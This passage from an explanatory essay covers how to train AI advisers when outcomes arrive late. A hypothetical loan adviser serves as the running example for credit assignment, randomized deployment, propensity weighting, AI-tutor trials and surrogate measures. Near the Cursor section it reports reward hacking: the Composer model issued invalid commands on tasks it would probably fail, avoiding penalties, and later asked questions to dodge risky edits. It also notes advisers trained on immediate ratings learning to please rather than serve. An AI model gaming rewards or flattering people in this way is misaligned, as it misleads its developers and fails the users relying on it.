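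*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) treats discounting as a rule of thumb that assigns credit by closeness in time. Developers accept it because distant rewards are noisy, and shrinking them makes training steadier. They could set the discount factor γ to 1, but then chance events over the whole two years would affect the credit for every piece of advice.

Hindsight credit assignment, which Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces closeness in time with a measure of contribution. The program looks back from an outcome and estimates how much more common an action is among cases that ended that way:

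w = P(action | situation, outcome) / P(action | situation) − 1.

If the adviser tells half of all firms to borrow, and 70% of those firms survive compared with 68% of the rest, then about 50.7% of the survivors will have received that advice. So w = 0.507/0.5 − 1, or about 0.014. By Bayes' rule this equals 0.70/0.69 − 1, the proportion by which advice to borrow raises the chance of survival above the average. The formula doesn't include the number of months between the advice and the outcome.

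The method can overstate an action's importance if the chosen outcome is too detailed. The best-known version measures how much an action contributed to reaching a particular later state, and a detailed state can reveal which action was taken. For example, a firm's accounts after two years show whether it took out a loan. If owners always follow the advice, the accounts also reveal what the adviser said, so the first probability becomes 1 and w becomes 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. This makes the advice to borrow look about seventy times as important as it was.

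Meulemans and colleagues fixed this with counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), which looks back from the reward alone, or from features that predict it. They tested it in a simulated corridor where the agent can pick up a key at the start, collects apples of varying value along the way, and needs the key to open a door to a treasure at the end. The apples add noise, and longer corridors have more of them. With 100 steps between the key and the door, the agent trained with COCOA learned to pick up the key, while the older hindsight method outperformed only the most basic form of reinforcement learning.

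COCOA has to learn its coefficients from the current policy's own attempts, including attempts that earned the reward. Meulemans and colleagues expect this to get harder in complex settings where rewards are rare. It would also be hard for a loan adviser, whose rewards arrive two years after the policy that earned them was in use. Despite the paper's title, COCOA doesn't determine whether a particular agent would have got its reward anyway, because its coefficients are averages over similar cases. Meulemans and colleagues describe that as a further step, which requires holding every outside influence fixed while changing the action.

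### Methods for language-model agents

In 2026 several groups adapted these ideas to language models that take many steps on a task. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), the model picks out its own first mistaken step after a failed attempt at a problem. The program goes back to the text just before that step, the model writes several new endings, and training adjusts only the endings. The endings all share the same beginning, so the beginning can't explain why some succeed and others fail. On coding problems, the model learned two to three times as fast with this method as with GRPO or with resets at randomly chosen steps.

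The same paper shows mathematically why the choice of step matters. If only a share p of the steps leaves room for improvement, random resets can need 1/p² times as many samples, which is a hundred times as many when p is one in ten. A developer who follows firms can't reset them, but a similar principle could help. Outcomes are scarce, and the developer can probably learn more about the advice from firms whose prospects were uncertain than from firms that were safe with or without it.

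Another approach scores actions in hindsight without rerunning anything. In *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026), the model computes how probable its action was given what it knew at the time, then again with the final result added to the prompt. The action gets more of the reward if the result makes it look more probable. With this method, a small model completed 96% of the tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, about five percentage points more than with a strong earlier method. Chakrabarti and Indurthi say that their scores measure relevance in retrospect, not causal contribution.

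The method also compares actions taken from matching states in different attempts at the same task, and an action without a match gets no credit from that comparison. Two attempts at heating a potato often reach the same state in the kitchen. But no two firms have the same accounts, so for the loan adviser, strict matching would find nothing to compare, and looser matching would group healthy firms with shaky ones.

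Language models can also explain outcomes in words. In *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the record of a complete attempt and name the earlier events that plausibly contributed to each result, with a weight for each. A program then moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights, and from there to the events that explain them. In one episode of the survival game Crafter, the program redistributed a final reward of 4.00 without changing the total. Some of it went to making a wooden sword and reaching stone, and part of that went further back, to placing a table.

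The method did best where rewards came latest. In Crafter episodes of 1,000 steps, it scored about twice as high as a rival method that also uses a language model, while ordinary reinforcement learning scored close to random play. But both Crafter and WordCraft, the other test game, have fixed recipes. In WordCraft, the researchers supplied the true recipes as a check, and Claude's explanations produced nearly the same score as those recipes did. For a small firm, Claude might give the sensible explanation that the loan paid for a van and the van brought in the client, but there is no recipe to check that against.

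Corcoll and colleagues also tried the method on recommendations, where delays occur in practice. In a simulator built from short-video viewing data, a hidden rule ended the session when the videos became too similar. A rule derived from explanations raised the total reward per session from 3.8 to 13.2, close to the 15.7 that the hidden rule allowed. The gain came from longer sessions, since the average reward per video fell slightly.

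Their largest test used the records of a global streaming service. The new model matched the service's actual recommendation 3.75 times as often as the baseline model did. Among recommendations after which the listener played at least two more items, it did so 4.00 times as often. The second figure is only about 1.07 times the first and adds little, because the test gave a score of zero whenever the model chose something else, so matching more of the old recommendations raises both figures. No listener received the new model's recommendations, so the test can't show whether they would have kept anyone listening for longer.

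### Checking the credit against replays

Because these tasks run inside a computer, researchers can test learned credit directly. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) took a model partway through a task, had it try different actions from the same point, and continued each one several times. They compared the average results with the ranking implied by an ordinary value function. The ranking was usually right near the end of a task, but little better than chance far from the end. The value function's predictions of the final result also got worse far from the end, but not by as much as its ranking of actions.

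For the loan adviser, this is a more serious problem than inaccurate forecasts, because it gives its advice at the start, long before the outcome. ALFWorld episodes last at most about 50 steps, and the tasks don't involve competitors or interest rates. A value function is unlikely to do better over two years of a firm's operations.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is very close to Sutton's. They add a second prediction, trained only on whether the task eventually succeeded, and credit each action with the rise or fall in that prediction that follows it. They also include later changes, with smaller weights, and rely less on the whole signal when its predictions have recently been poor. This raised success rates by up to 4.1 points over the best competing method. Counting only the change immediately after each action, as in the +0.07 example, lowered the average score on one test of tool use from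 51.75% to 39.75%, so it helps to wait and see whether a rise lasts.

*Credit Without Ground Truth* (Heady Zhang, 2026), a preprint, provides the most direct check on other credit signals. At each step of 50 attempts at ALFWorld tasks, the program returned to the exact state, repeated the original action at least three times, tried four alternatives at least three times each, and continued every branch to the end. This took 20,538 replays. Only about 30% of the steps where a comparison was possible had any measurable effect on success. The preprint compares these effects with two kinds of credit used in training: scores from a separate language model acting as a judge and an earlier version of the hindsight scores.

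In the first version of the preprint, the rank correlation with the replays was 0.11 for the judge's scores and 0.02 for the hindsight scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Zhang concluded that neither could identify the important steps better than chance. In the revised version, Zhang reports that the judge's scores agree weakly but positively with the replays and that the hindsight scores show no detectable agreement, but leaves open whether either can identify the important steps better than chance.

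The first version also suggested why the hindsight scores failed. They had a correlation of about 0.75 with the probability the model originally gave its own action, so an action got credit mainly for being typical of the model. Chakrabarti and Indurthi's method divides by that probability, which should help. But when Heady Zhang statistically removed the probability's influence, the adjusted scores had almost no relation to the replays.

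The audit is too coarse to reveal much about small effects. For the many steps where every replay failed, it rules out only effects larger than about 63 percentage points. It also tested only one simulated environment, and mostly one small model. Still, its training experiment is a reason to be cautious about claims that better credit assignment explains better training results. Differences in results between credit rules came from how many updates each rule produced, and no rule reliably improved on the untrained model.

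### Forecasts and choices

Real outcomes already work well as rewards for one job, forecasting. In 2025 Benjamin Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small language model to forecast events, using questions from a prediction market. They rewarded it according to the answers once these were known, and it became about as accurate as OpenAI's o1, a leading model of the time, with better-calibrated probabilities. Sutton complained to Patel that language models have no real predictions about the world because they don't change when something unexpected happens. Training on resolved questions does change them in response to unexpected outcomes, though only when a developer runs it.

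Learned predictions of the final outcome work because we can score a forecast without knowing what caused the outcome. A common score is the squared error, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If a model gives a firm a 70% chance of surviving and the firm survives, the error is 0.09. If the firm closes, it is 0.49. Over many firms, the model gets the lowest average error by predicting the true probabilities, even if the owners' skill and the rents affected the results most.

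Choosing between borrowing and waiting requires comparing two outcomes, but only one can be observed for each firm. Suppose the developer has a model forecast whether a firm will survive under each kind of advice. The firm's actual outcome can be used to score only the forecast for the advice its owner received. If the adviser chose at random, both forecasts are tested on similar firms and both can become accurate. If the firms it told to borrow were mostly healthy, the model can be perfectly calibrated for the firms that borrowed and for those that waited, and still be wrong about how either group would have fared with the other advice.

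Even when advice is random, training a model to forecast outcomes does very little to make it learn the advice's effect. Suppose half of a group of otherwise identical firms are told to borrow. A model that predicts 69% for every firm has an average squared error of 0.2139. A model that predicts the correct figures for the two halves, 70% and 68%, has an error of 0.2138. A developer who selected value functions by their accuracy would barely notice the difference, although only the second model captures the effect, which is all the adviser needs. Liu and colleagues' check on the reliability of their predictions has the same limitation, since it measures how well the predictions match outcomes overall.

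Simulated outcomes let people judge choices sooner. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues studied AI advisers that help people with decisions such as which product to buy. Training on immediate ratings made the advisers better at pleasing people but often worse at serving their interests. In their method, hindsight simulation, the rater first sees a plausible account of what happened next, for instance that the customer bought the product and found that it lacked a feature they needed. Advisers trained on these ratings were more useful to people.

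That is encouraging for a system that gives advice, because it shows that delaying the rating can correct some of the flattery without delaying the training. But the simulation only has to reveal whether a product has the feature, which is already settled. A simulation of a firm's next two years would be open to Reed's objection that customers reveal what they want only when they buy.

### Learning what actions do

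A developer can train a value function only on firms whose two years are over, and those firms used an older version of the adviser. If a new version recommends a type of loan that no earlier firm took, the predicted value of that loan is a guess based on other loans.

The deeper objection is that a value function predicts outcomes without showing what causes them. Pignatelli and colleagues note that action values capture a statistical correlation between actions and outcomes, which is enough to choose well in a fixed task but may mislead when conditions change. They consider causal influence more reliable but much harder to learn from records. This is seldom a problem for a backgammon program, because everything relevant is visible on the board and the program tries many different moves. But a firm's accounts omit much that is relevant, and if an adviser always gives healthy firms the same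 advice, its records contain no evidence of what different advice would have done for them.

Sutton's fuller reply is that an agent needs more than a value function. In the interview with Patel, he describes four parts: a policy, a value function, a perception component that identifies the current situation, and a model of how the world changes in response to actions. This model, usually called a world model, learns from everything the agent observes, of which the reward is only a small part. A loan adviser would see orders, late payments and bank balances every week, so it could learn a great deal about how firms respond to debt long before the first of them reached its second anniversary.

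Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant choosing between recommending a gym and recommending a podcast. Its world model predicts how the user's heart rate and sleep would change after each, and the assistant picks the better one. An adviser could similarly use a firm's accounts to predict what would happen with a loan and without one, which would give it an estimate of the outcome that nobody sees. Parts of that estimate could be very good, since the repayments on a loan follow from its terms, but it is harder to predict whether a new van bought with the loan would bring in customers.

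In a survey, Chenchen Zhang treats results from world models as proxies for causal credit until someone has checked them against real interventions or continuations. A world model that learns from confounded records inherits the confounding, so its simulated borrowers may do too well. More weekly data would make the simulation more detailed without correcting this. Sutton describes how such a model learns: "You did things, you saw what happened". For the loan adviser, this means having given both kinds of advice to similar firms, for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

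## The case for randomized deployment

A developer can create such records on purpose. In randomized deployment, the developer randomly chooses which model or action each real user gets and records the probabilities. This removes confounding and needs no simulator or replays, but the developer still has to wait two years to learn which firms survived.

### Where chance can come in

Chance can decide which model an owner gets, which kind of advice the model leans towards, or each single recommendation.

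Randomizing models is already routine. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, draw on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. They report that platforms with over ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run more than 100,000. Experiments typically last between three days and three months. The companies care about results a quarter or a year away, but the participants agreed that ordinary experiments are too short to measure them. Sigerson and colleagues still conclude that "there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". For the loan adviser, that would mean giving a random half of the owners the new model, keeping the other half on the old one, and counting the surviving firms two years later. The comparison would measure the effect of the new model as a whole.

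To randomize the kind of advice, the developer uses the same model for every owner but adds one of two lines to its instructions. For a random half of the owners, the added instruction is to favor borrowing when the case is close, and for the other half it is to favor waiting. Owners with clear cases get the same advice they would have got without the added line. The drawback is that the effect of the advice is harder to detect. If the two lines move the share of firms told to borrow from 40% to 60%, only a fifth of the firms get different advice because of them, and a two-point effect on those firms appears as a 0.4-point gap between the halves.

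Randomizing each recommendation gives the most direct comparison. Health researchers do this with phone apps in micro-randomized trials, which repeatedly randomize what the app does for each person, every time it could act. In a well-known six-week trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, 44 adults used the app and wore an activity tracker. Up to five times a day, at times the user had chosen, the app sent an activity suggestion with probability 0.6. It also randomized whether the suggestion was to go for a walk or just to break up a period of sitting. The tracker then counted steps for 30 minutes. The 44 participants could therefore provide up to 9,240 randomized decisions.

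On average, a suggestion added 35 steps to the usual 253, a rise of 14% that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Suggestions to walk added 59 steps, while suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect. At the start of the study, a suggestion of either kind added 167 steps, but the effect shrank as the weeks passed. A trial that gave half the participants the app and the other half nothing could have shown whether the app helped, but not which kind of suggestion helped.

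The design works so well partly because the outcome comes quickly. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reanalyzes the data, the decision times were about two and a half hours apart, so the app finished counting steps long before it made the next decision. Each count followed one new random choice. By contrast, a firm's survival at month 24 is a single outcome that follows every piece of advice the owner received in two years. A follow-up trial, HeartSteps II, kept randomizing suggestions for a year, according to its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*. A longer trial yields many more decisions per person, but it doesn't by itself lengthen the time between a decision and the outcome measured for it.

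### Sampling as a running experiment

Language models already make random choices. For each token, a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program normally draws one according to those probabilities. Two owners who send identical accounts and questions may therefore get different advice.

An action's propensity is the probability that a policy chooses it in a given situation. In a language model, propensities depend only on the context, meaning the instructions, the owner's messages and any attached documents, and a random number then determines which action the model takes. A saved context therefore contains everything about the firm that can have influenced the advice, and two firms with the same context are as comparable as two patients in a clinical trial. A human banker's advice, by contrast, may depend on things that were never recorded, such as a dislike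 of the owner's handshake.

Policy-gradient methods, the family of training methods that includes GRPO, rely on this randomness. Suppose the adviser tells every firm to borrow with probability p. Average survival is then

J(p) = 0.70p + 0.68(1 − p).

The slope of this line is 0.02, which is the average effect of the advice. The developer doesn't know the two survival rates in advance, but every firm supplies a rough estimate of the slope: Y/p if the adviser told it to borrow, and −Y/(1 − p) if the adviser told it to wait. Over many firms, these estimates average

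p × 0.70/p − (1 − p) × 0.68/(1 − p) = 0.70 − 0.68 = 0.02.

Policy-gradient training follows estimates of this kind. It resembles a continuous experiment in which each update makes the actions that have done better so far slightly more likely. This doesn't require working out what would have happened to any particular firm.

However, the experiment gets weaker as the model becomes more certain. Training usually acts on the log-odds of an action, and a small change in the log-odds changes the action's probability, p, by only p(1 − p) times as much. At even odds, the training signal is 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.005. When the adviser recommends borrowing 90% of the time, the signal is 0.0018. At 99.9% it is about 0.00002, so the adviser learns almost nothing from the outcomes.

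Software features such as memory and answer regeneration can also bias the experiment. If an adviser uses a memory of earlier conversations that nobody saves, the recorded context is incomplete and may omit a confounder. A nervous owner may also keep asking for new answers until the adviser tells her to wait. Her final advice then depends partly on her own choice, and nervous owners may run different kinds of firms from confident ones. The developer can avoid this second problem by analyzing the first answer each owner received, whatever she did afterwards.

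A more basic difficulty is that differently worded replies seldom amount to different actions. If the developer samples a thousand replies to the same owner, all of them may recommend the loan, even if no two are identical. Random sampling would then have varied only the wording, so training on two-year survival would compare these wordings with each other and never compare borrowing with waiting.

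The propensity of a text also differs from the propensity of the advice in it. Any particular 300-word reply is very unlikely, but the probability of advice to borrow is the sum of the probabilities of every text that recommends borrowing. There are too many such texts to add up, so a developer can instead draw a thousand replies to the same context, sort them into "borrow" and "wait", and use the share of each as an estimate. This takes computing time, but it is easier than finding more firms.

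### Actions that the adviser never takes

A developer can compare two actions only in situations where each had some chance of being taken. Statisticians call this condition overlap. If an adviser tells a tenth of all firms to wait but never tells a healthy firm to wait, the condition isn't met for healthy firms.

The developer can guarantee overlap by giving every firm a minimum chance, say 5%, of receiving each kind of advice. But the adviser would then sometimes tell an owner to wait even when everything in her accounts points towards borrowing. If borrowing raises the survival rate by two percentage points, about twenty fewer firms will survive for every thousand told to wait.

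Researchers usually justify such a risk on the grounds that nobody yet knows which treatment is better. That is reasonably accurate for two kinds of loan advice that differ by at most two points, but much less so for a firm with a profitable order it can't fill without cash, and it becomes less accurate for every firm as results come in. One compromise is to randomize only when the adviser estimates that the two options are about equally good. This keeps the expected loss to any owner small, but the results then apply only to firms whose cases were close, and the advice may matter least to those firms.

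The owner should be told that chance may decide the advice she gets, and asked for her consent, because people who ask for advice reasonably assume they are getting the adviser's best judgment. Telling her can weaken the experiment, since she may ignore advice she knows was chosen at random, and owners who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. The HeartSteps researchers could ask for consent without much trouble because a participant loses little by missing a reminder to walk. In HeartSteps II, a university review board approved the consent procedures before anyone enrolled. Loan advice affects people's livelihoods, so consent is more important and probably harder to get.

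A model that samples its replies already gives some owners worse advice by chance, even when no one is running an experiment. Recording the probability of each recommendation and following up with the firms doesn't add to that harm. Making an unlikely recommendation more often in order to learn about it does add to the harm, so that step needs a justification.

### Weighting outcomes by propensity

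When an adviser favors some actions over others, the developer can correct for its preferences by dividing each outcome by the propensity of the action that came before it. This is inverse-propensity weighting. To estimate how many firms would survive if the adviser told all of them to borrow, the developer computes

(1/n) × Σ Y / P(borrow | context),

where n is the number of all firms and the sum runs over those that the adviser told to borrow. A firm that had a 10% chance of getting this advice counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar firms that got the other advice.

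To see why this works, suppose a firm has probability P of being told to borrow. It contributes Y(borrow)/P to the sum if it is told to borrow and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is P × Y(borrow)/P = Y(borrow), its potential outcome. This holds for every firm, healthy or shaky, so the average over all firms is correct in expectation.

Suppose the adviser tells each of 1,000 firms to borrow with probability 0.9. It tells 900 to borrow, of which 630 survive, and 100 to wait, of which 68 survive. The weighted estimates are

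- borrow: (630/0.9)/1,000 = 70%
- wait: (68/0.1)/1,000 = 68%.

The standard error of the two-point difference, meaning its typical error from chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30/900 + 0.68 × 0.32/100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The developer has an unbiased estimate of the effect and still can't tell whether borrowing or waiting is better. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the 100 firms told to wait, so adding more firms to the other group would hardly help.

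In this example the weights make no difference to the survival rates, because every firm had the same propensity. They matter when the adviser treats different firms differently. Take 10,000 firms, half of them healthy and half shaky, and an adviser that tells healthy firms to borrow 90% of the time and shaky ones 10% of the time:

| | Told to borrow | Of these, survived | Told to wait | Of these, survived |
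|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy firms | 4,500 | 3,825 | 500 | 415 |
| Shaky firms | 500 | 275 | 4,500 | 2,385 |

A simple count gives 82% survival among the firms told to borrow and 56% among those told to wait, but this 26-point gap is almost entirely due to confounding. After weighting by the recorded propensities, survival is (3,825/0.9 + 275/0.1)/10,000, or 70%, with advice to borrow and (415/0.1 + 2,385/0.9)/10,000, or 68%, with advice to wait. The developer can make this correction from the recorded propensities without deciding what makes a firm healthy.

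The developer can use the same records to estimate how an undeployed adviser would do, by multiplying each outcome by the new adviser's probability of giving that advice and dividing by the old adviser's. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) tested this on ads in the Bing search engine. An ad had to clear a minimum score, called a reserve, to appear above the search results. For five weeks the researchers multiplied the reserves on 22 million result pages by random numbers, which averaged 1 and mostly lay between about 0.5 and 1.75. They then reweighted the pages to estimate how many ads Bing would have shown, and how many clicks and how much revenue it would have received, with higher or lower reserves.

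They also checked the estimates by lowering the reserves by about 18% on another set of pages, and the measurements there closely matched. The randomization slightly increased the number of ads in the prominent spot, but did not significantly change clicks or revenue. One set of records could be used to answer many questions, including some about rules that would treat a search for car insurance differently from a search for a term in philosophy. But the estimates quickly became uncertain for reserves outside the range the experiment had explored.

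Rare actions are a problem even inside that range, because a single page with an enormous weight can dominate the estimate. Bottou and colleagues drop cases whose weight exceeds a limit and then calculate how far the dropped cases could have changed the answer. This separates two sources of uncertainty. More of the same records will reduce uncertainty that comes from having too few, but the developer has to change the experiment if the uncertainty comes from actions the system rarely took. For example, if a loan adviser hardly ever tells healthy firms to wait, following another ten thousand firms for two years could reveal little about the effects of that advice.

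The Bing test is strong evidence that the weighting works, but only for outcomes that come almost at once. Bottou and colleagues randomized each page separately, regardless of who was looking at it, and estimated what would have happened if users and advertisers had not reacted to the change. They knew this was a simplification, noting that each page adds a little to a user's satisfaction and that the effects become measurable only after a few weeks, when they can't be traced to any single page.

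### Twenty choices in a row

An adviser that works with a firm for two years might make 20 recommendations, each chosen at random between two options with equal probability. That gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. A developer who wanted to know how firms fare under one exact sequence would need about a million firms to expect a single match, and would have to give that firm a weight of about a million.

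Modest changes are far easier to evaluate. Suppose a new adviser would choose one option 55% of the time instead of 50%, at each of the 20 steps. No firm's weight can exceed 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. A common rule of thumb divides the number of firms by the average squared weight, which here is

(0.55²/0.5 + 0.45²/0.5)²⁰ ≈ 1.22,

so 1,000 firms are worth about 820. If the new adviser would choose that option 90% of the time, the average squared weight is close to 20,000, and a thousand firms are worth less than one. This is one reason why developers prefer to train on fresh data and change the model in small steps. With outcomes two years old, the present adviser may be a long way from the one that gave the advice.

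The developer can also estimate the effect of one recommendation at a time, as in the HeartSteps study. With 1,000 firms, each of the 20 choices splits them into two groups of about 500, and every comparison uses all 1,000 firms. Each comparison gives the effect of one choice averaged over whatever came before and after it. The developer won't learn that an early loan helps only when the owner later hires somebody, unless they look for that combination. The method also assumes that one firm's advice doesn't affect another firm's survival, which is doubtful if the two are neighboring bakeries.

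### Training on users' responses at Cursor

Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, already trains its models on how people respond to them in real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company gives users the current version of its coding model, Composer, turns their reactions into rewards and uses these to adjust the model's weights. The new version replaces the old one if it passes a set of tests. The whole cycle takes about five hours. Cursor trains this way for a reason close to Reed's objection to simulators, which is that developers can simulate the computer on which Composer runs its commands much more easily than they can simulate the person giving the instructions.

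In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the method made the model's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less common. A company can detect improvements this small only with a great many users. The volume is even greater for Cursor's other model, Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Patel says it handles more than 400 million requests a day, all used to predict which edits people will accept. He sees this as a sign of how limited such training still is, because every model that has successfully learned from live use has had to learn the same thing from millions of people.

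Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Cursor tries to train each version only on reactions to that version, because older data make training harder and raise the risk of reinforcing a habit too much. A two-year outcome would arrive about 3,500 versions late. Jackson and colleagues expect longer delays as models work on bigger tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will be judging a finished piece of work. That judgment would still come long before anyone could know whether the software was worth building.

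Missing outcomes can also distort training, as Cursor found with Composer. At first the company discarded any attempt in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it would probably fail, since a discarded attempt carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later Composer began asking users questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, and the company had to change the reward again.

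A loan adviser could go wrong in the same way without issuing any broken commands. Owners whose firms have closed are less likely to answer a survey two years later. If the developer leaves out firms that don't reply, training will favor advice that damages firms so badly that their owners don't respond. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but the developer also has to find out what happened to the missing firms to keep the comparison fair.

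### Three trials of AI tutors

The best evidence on how AI affects people over weeks and months comes from schools. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the trial randomly assigned half of the classrooms to lessons with Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini model. Teachers planned these lessons and had students work in pairs, for two periods a week over eight weeks. On a final test, students in those classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than students in the other classrooms (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). That would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Students who were already good at mathematics gained more.

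The gain can only be attributed to the whole arrangement, including the tablets, the work in pairs and the teachers' planning. Google also replaced the Gemini model with a newer one six weeks into the trial, so the result covers two models. The students and Gemini exchanged 113,344 messages, and the trial's design provides no way to tell which messages helped students learn.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran a longer trial with 18 middle schools in Tennessee. For two school years, randomly selected grades in each school used the Khan Academy practice website and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their remedial mathematics sessions, while other grades kept their usual sessions. Mathematics scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, and by 0.08 in the second year. Students who improved tended to leave the remedial program, which created a version of the missing-firms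 problem, so Oreopoulos and Low kept everyone in the sample. If they had compared only the students still enrolled, the treated group would have started out significantly weaker because it had lost stronger students.

It is doubtful that the AI tutor contributed to these gains. Oreopoulos and Low write that "nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it". Students using Khan Academy without Khanmigo seem to gain about as much per hour of practice, and in most of the schools the comparison grades used practice software too. Almost every student tried Khanmigo at least once, but in the second year the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt.

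The third trial, at the University of Maryland, found harm. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomized 30 instructors, who taught 2,379 students. Some instructors could offer their students an AI assistant on the course website, and the rest taught as usual. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations and only weakly significant. Recorded participation in online coursework fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

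Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. If they accounted for the whole drop of 0.29 standard deviations, each of them would have lost nearly two standard deviations on average, which is hard to believe when many of them opened the tool only once. Most instructors also left it in a mode that simply gave answers. Perhaps having the assistant changed how instructors taught or how all students treated the course. The drop could also be due to chance, because with 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could shift the average. The trial measured the effect of giving a class access, so it would be a mistake to blame the assistant's explanations for grades earned mostly by students who never read one.

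Another trial gives reason not to generalize from Maryland. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) used uncurved scores from exams that students typically took on paper and under supervision, and compared each class's change from past results. Instructor-designed AI tools raised learning by 0.32 standard deviations. Credit is spread even more widely here, because the result is an average over whatever each instructor chose to build.

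### Who goes without

Each of these trials withheld what it was testing from some people. In Sierra Leone, a national ethics committee approved the plan, and Google obtained consent from parents and teachers and agreement from students before the trial began. The other classrooms continued their normal lessons. If the Maryland estimate is right, the students who went without the assistant were better off, which is a good argument for testing a tool before giving it to everyone.

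When people expect a tool to help, researchers can give it to everyone but randomize when they get it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) used this design in a university course on proofs, with 75 students getting AI help earlier and 78 getting it later. While only the early group had access, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On a midterm exam without AI, the two groups did not differ significantly, and the estimated effect of early access was slightly negative.

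The arrangement is fairer, but it ends the comparison as soon as the second group gets access. That is fine when the outcome is an exam result a few weeks away. To learn about two-year survival, the developer would have to keep the second group of owners waiting two years for access, and by then they would already have made many of their decisions about borrowing.

### From a tutor to an explanation

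Researchers have also randomized AI tutoring on a smaller scale. Oreopoulos and Low describe a trial in five British secondary schools that randomly assigned each tutoring session to either a human tutor or an AI whose draft messages were checked by a human. Students did at least as well in the AI sessions. Oreopoulos and Low also ran their own experiment with a single class, in which access to an AI tutor made students more accurate on the next question. This comparison got closer to the tutor's individual actions, but the effect on a short test a week later, though positive, was small and too imprecise to be sure of.

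Google says it wants future trials to connect particular tutoring moves with what students learn. Transcripts from classrooms that all used Gemini won't be enough, because a tutor presumably gives more hints to students who are struggling, which would make hints appear to lower scores. To find out whether a hint works better than a worked example, Gemini would have to choose between them at random in situations where either is reasonable, and record the probability of each choice. Researchers could then compare the students' exam results, using those probabilities to weight them.

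## The case for short-run measures that stand in for late outcomes

The developer could avoid the two-year wait that randomized deployment still requires by using an early measurement in place of the late outcome. Statisticians call such a measurement a surrogate, and medical researchers have relied on surrogates for decades. A cancer trial may record whether tumors shrink, because it would take years to see which patients live longer. The developer could likewise reward the adviser based on each firm's cash after three months.

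### From a single measure to an index

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for when an early measure can stand in for a late outcome. Once we know the early measure, knowing which treatment somebody received should not improve our prediction of the late outcome. Tumor size meets the condition if patients whose tumors have shrunk equally have the same prospects on either drug, which would not be true if one of the drugs also damaged the heart.

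A single measure seldom captures everything a treatment does, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measures into one prediction of the late outcome, called a surrogate index. Their method needs data from a recent experiment, for which only the early measures are available, and older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome. The older records need not show who received which treatment. The analyst learns from them how the early measures predict the late outcome, uses this to predict the outcome for everyone in the experiment, and compares the average prediction between the experiment's two groups.

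Suppose that in the old records, 80% of firms with healthy cash after three months survived for two years, compared with 50% of the others. In the new experiment, 60% of the firms told to wait have healthy cash after three months, and so do 66% of the firms told to borrow. The predicted survival rates are

- wait: 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 68.0%
- borrow: 0.66 × 0.80 + 0.34 × 0.50 = 69.8%.

The predicted effect is +1.8 points, close to the two points that the randomized comparison found. The developer has this estimate 21 months sooner.

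To state when the prediction is right, write W for the advice, S for the early measures, X for what the developer knew about the firm beforehand, Y for survival, and G for the dataset the firm belongs to. The sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and the bar means "among firms with the same". Athey and colleagues show that the predicted effect equals the true average effect under three conditions:

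- **Unconfoundedness**, in the experiment: W ⊥ (Y(borrow), Y(wait), S(borrow), S(wait)) | X. Among firms that looked alike beforehand, the advice a firm got is unrelated to how it would have done on either advice.
- **Surrogacy**, in the experiment: W ⊥ Y | S, X. Among firms with the same background and the same early measures, those told to borrow survive as often as those told to wait. This is Prentice's condition.
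- **Comparability**: G ⊥ Y | S, X. A firm with a given background and given early measures survives as often in the experiment as in the old records.

The experiment also needs overlap between the two kinds of advice, and the old records have to include firms like those in the experiment.

Randomization guarantees only one of the three conditions, unconfoundedness. The developer could easily check surrogacy if it had data on the advice, the early measures and survival for the same firms, but then it would not need a surrogate. Athey and colleagues prove that the three conditions together have no testable implications in the two datasets the method uses, so the developer has to argue for them from what it knows about small firms.

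### The surrogate paradox

Suppose the extra healthy balances among firms told to borrow are simply the borrowed money, and that repayments later cost these firms three points of survival, whatever their cash looked like at three months. Their survival rate is then 77% with healthy cash and 47% without it, which comes to

0.66 × 0.77 + 0.34 × 0.47 = 66.8%.

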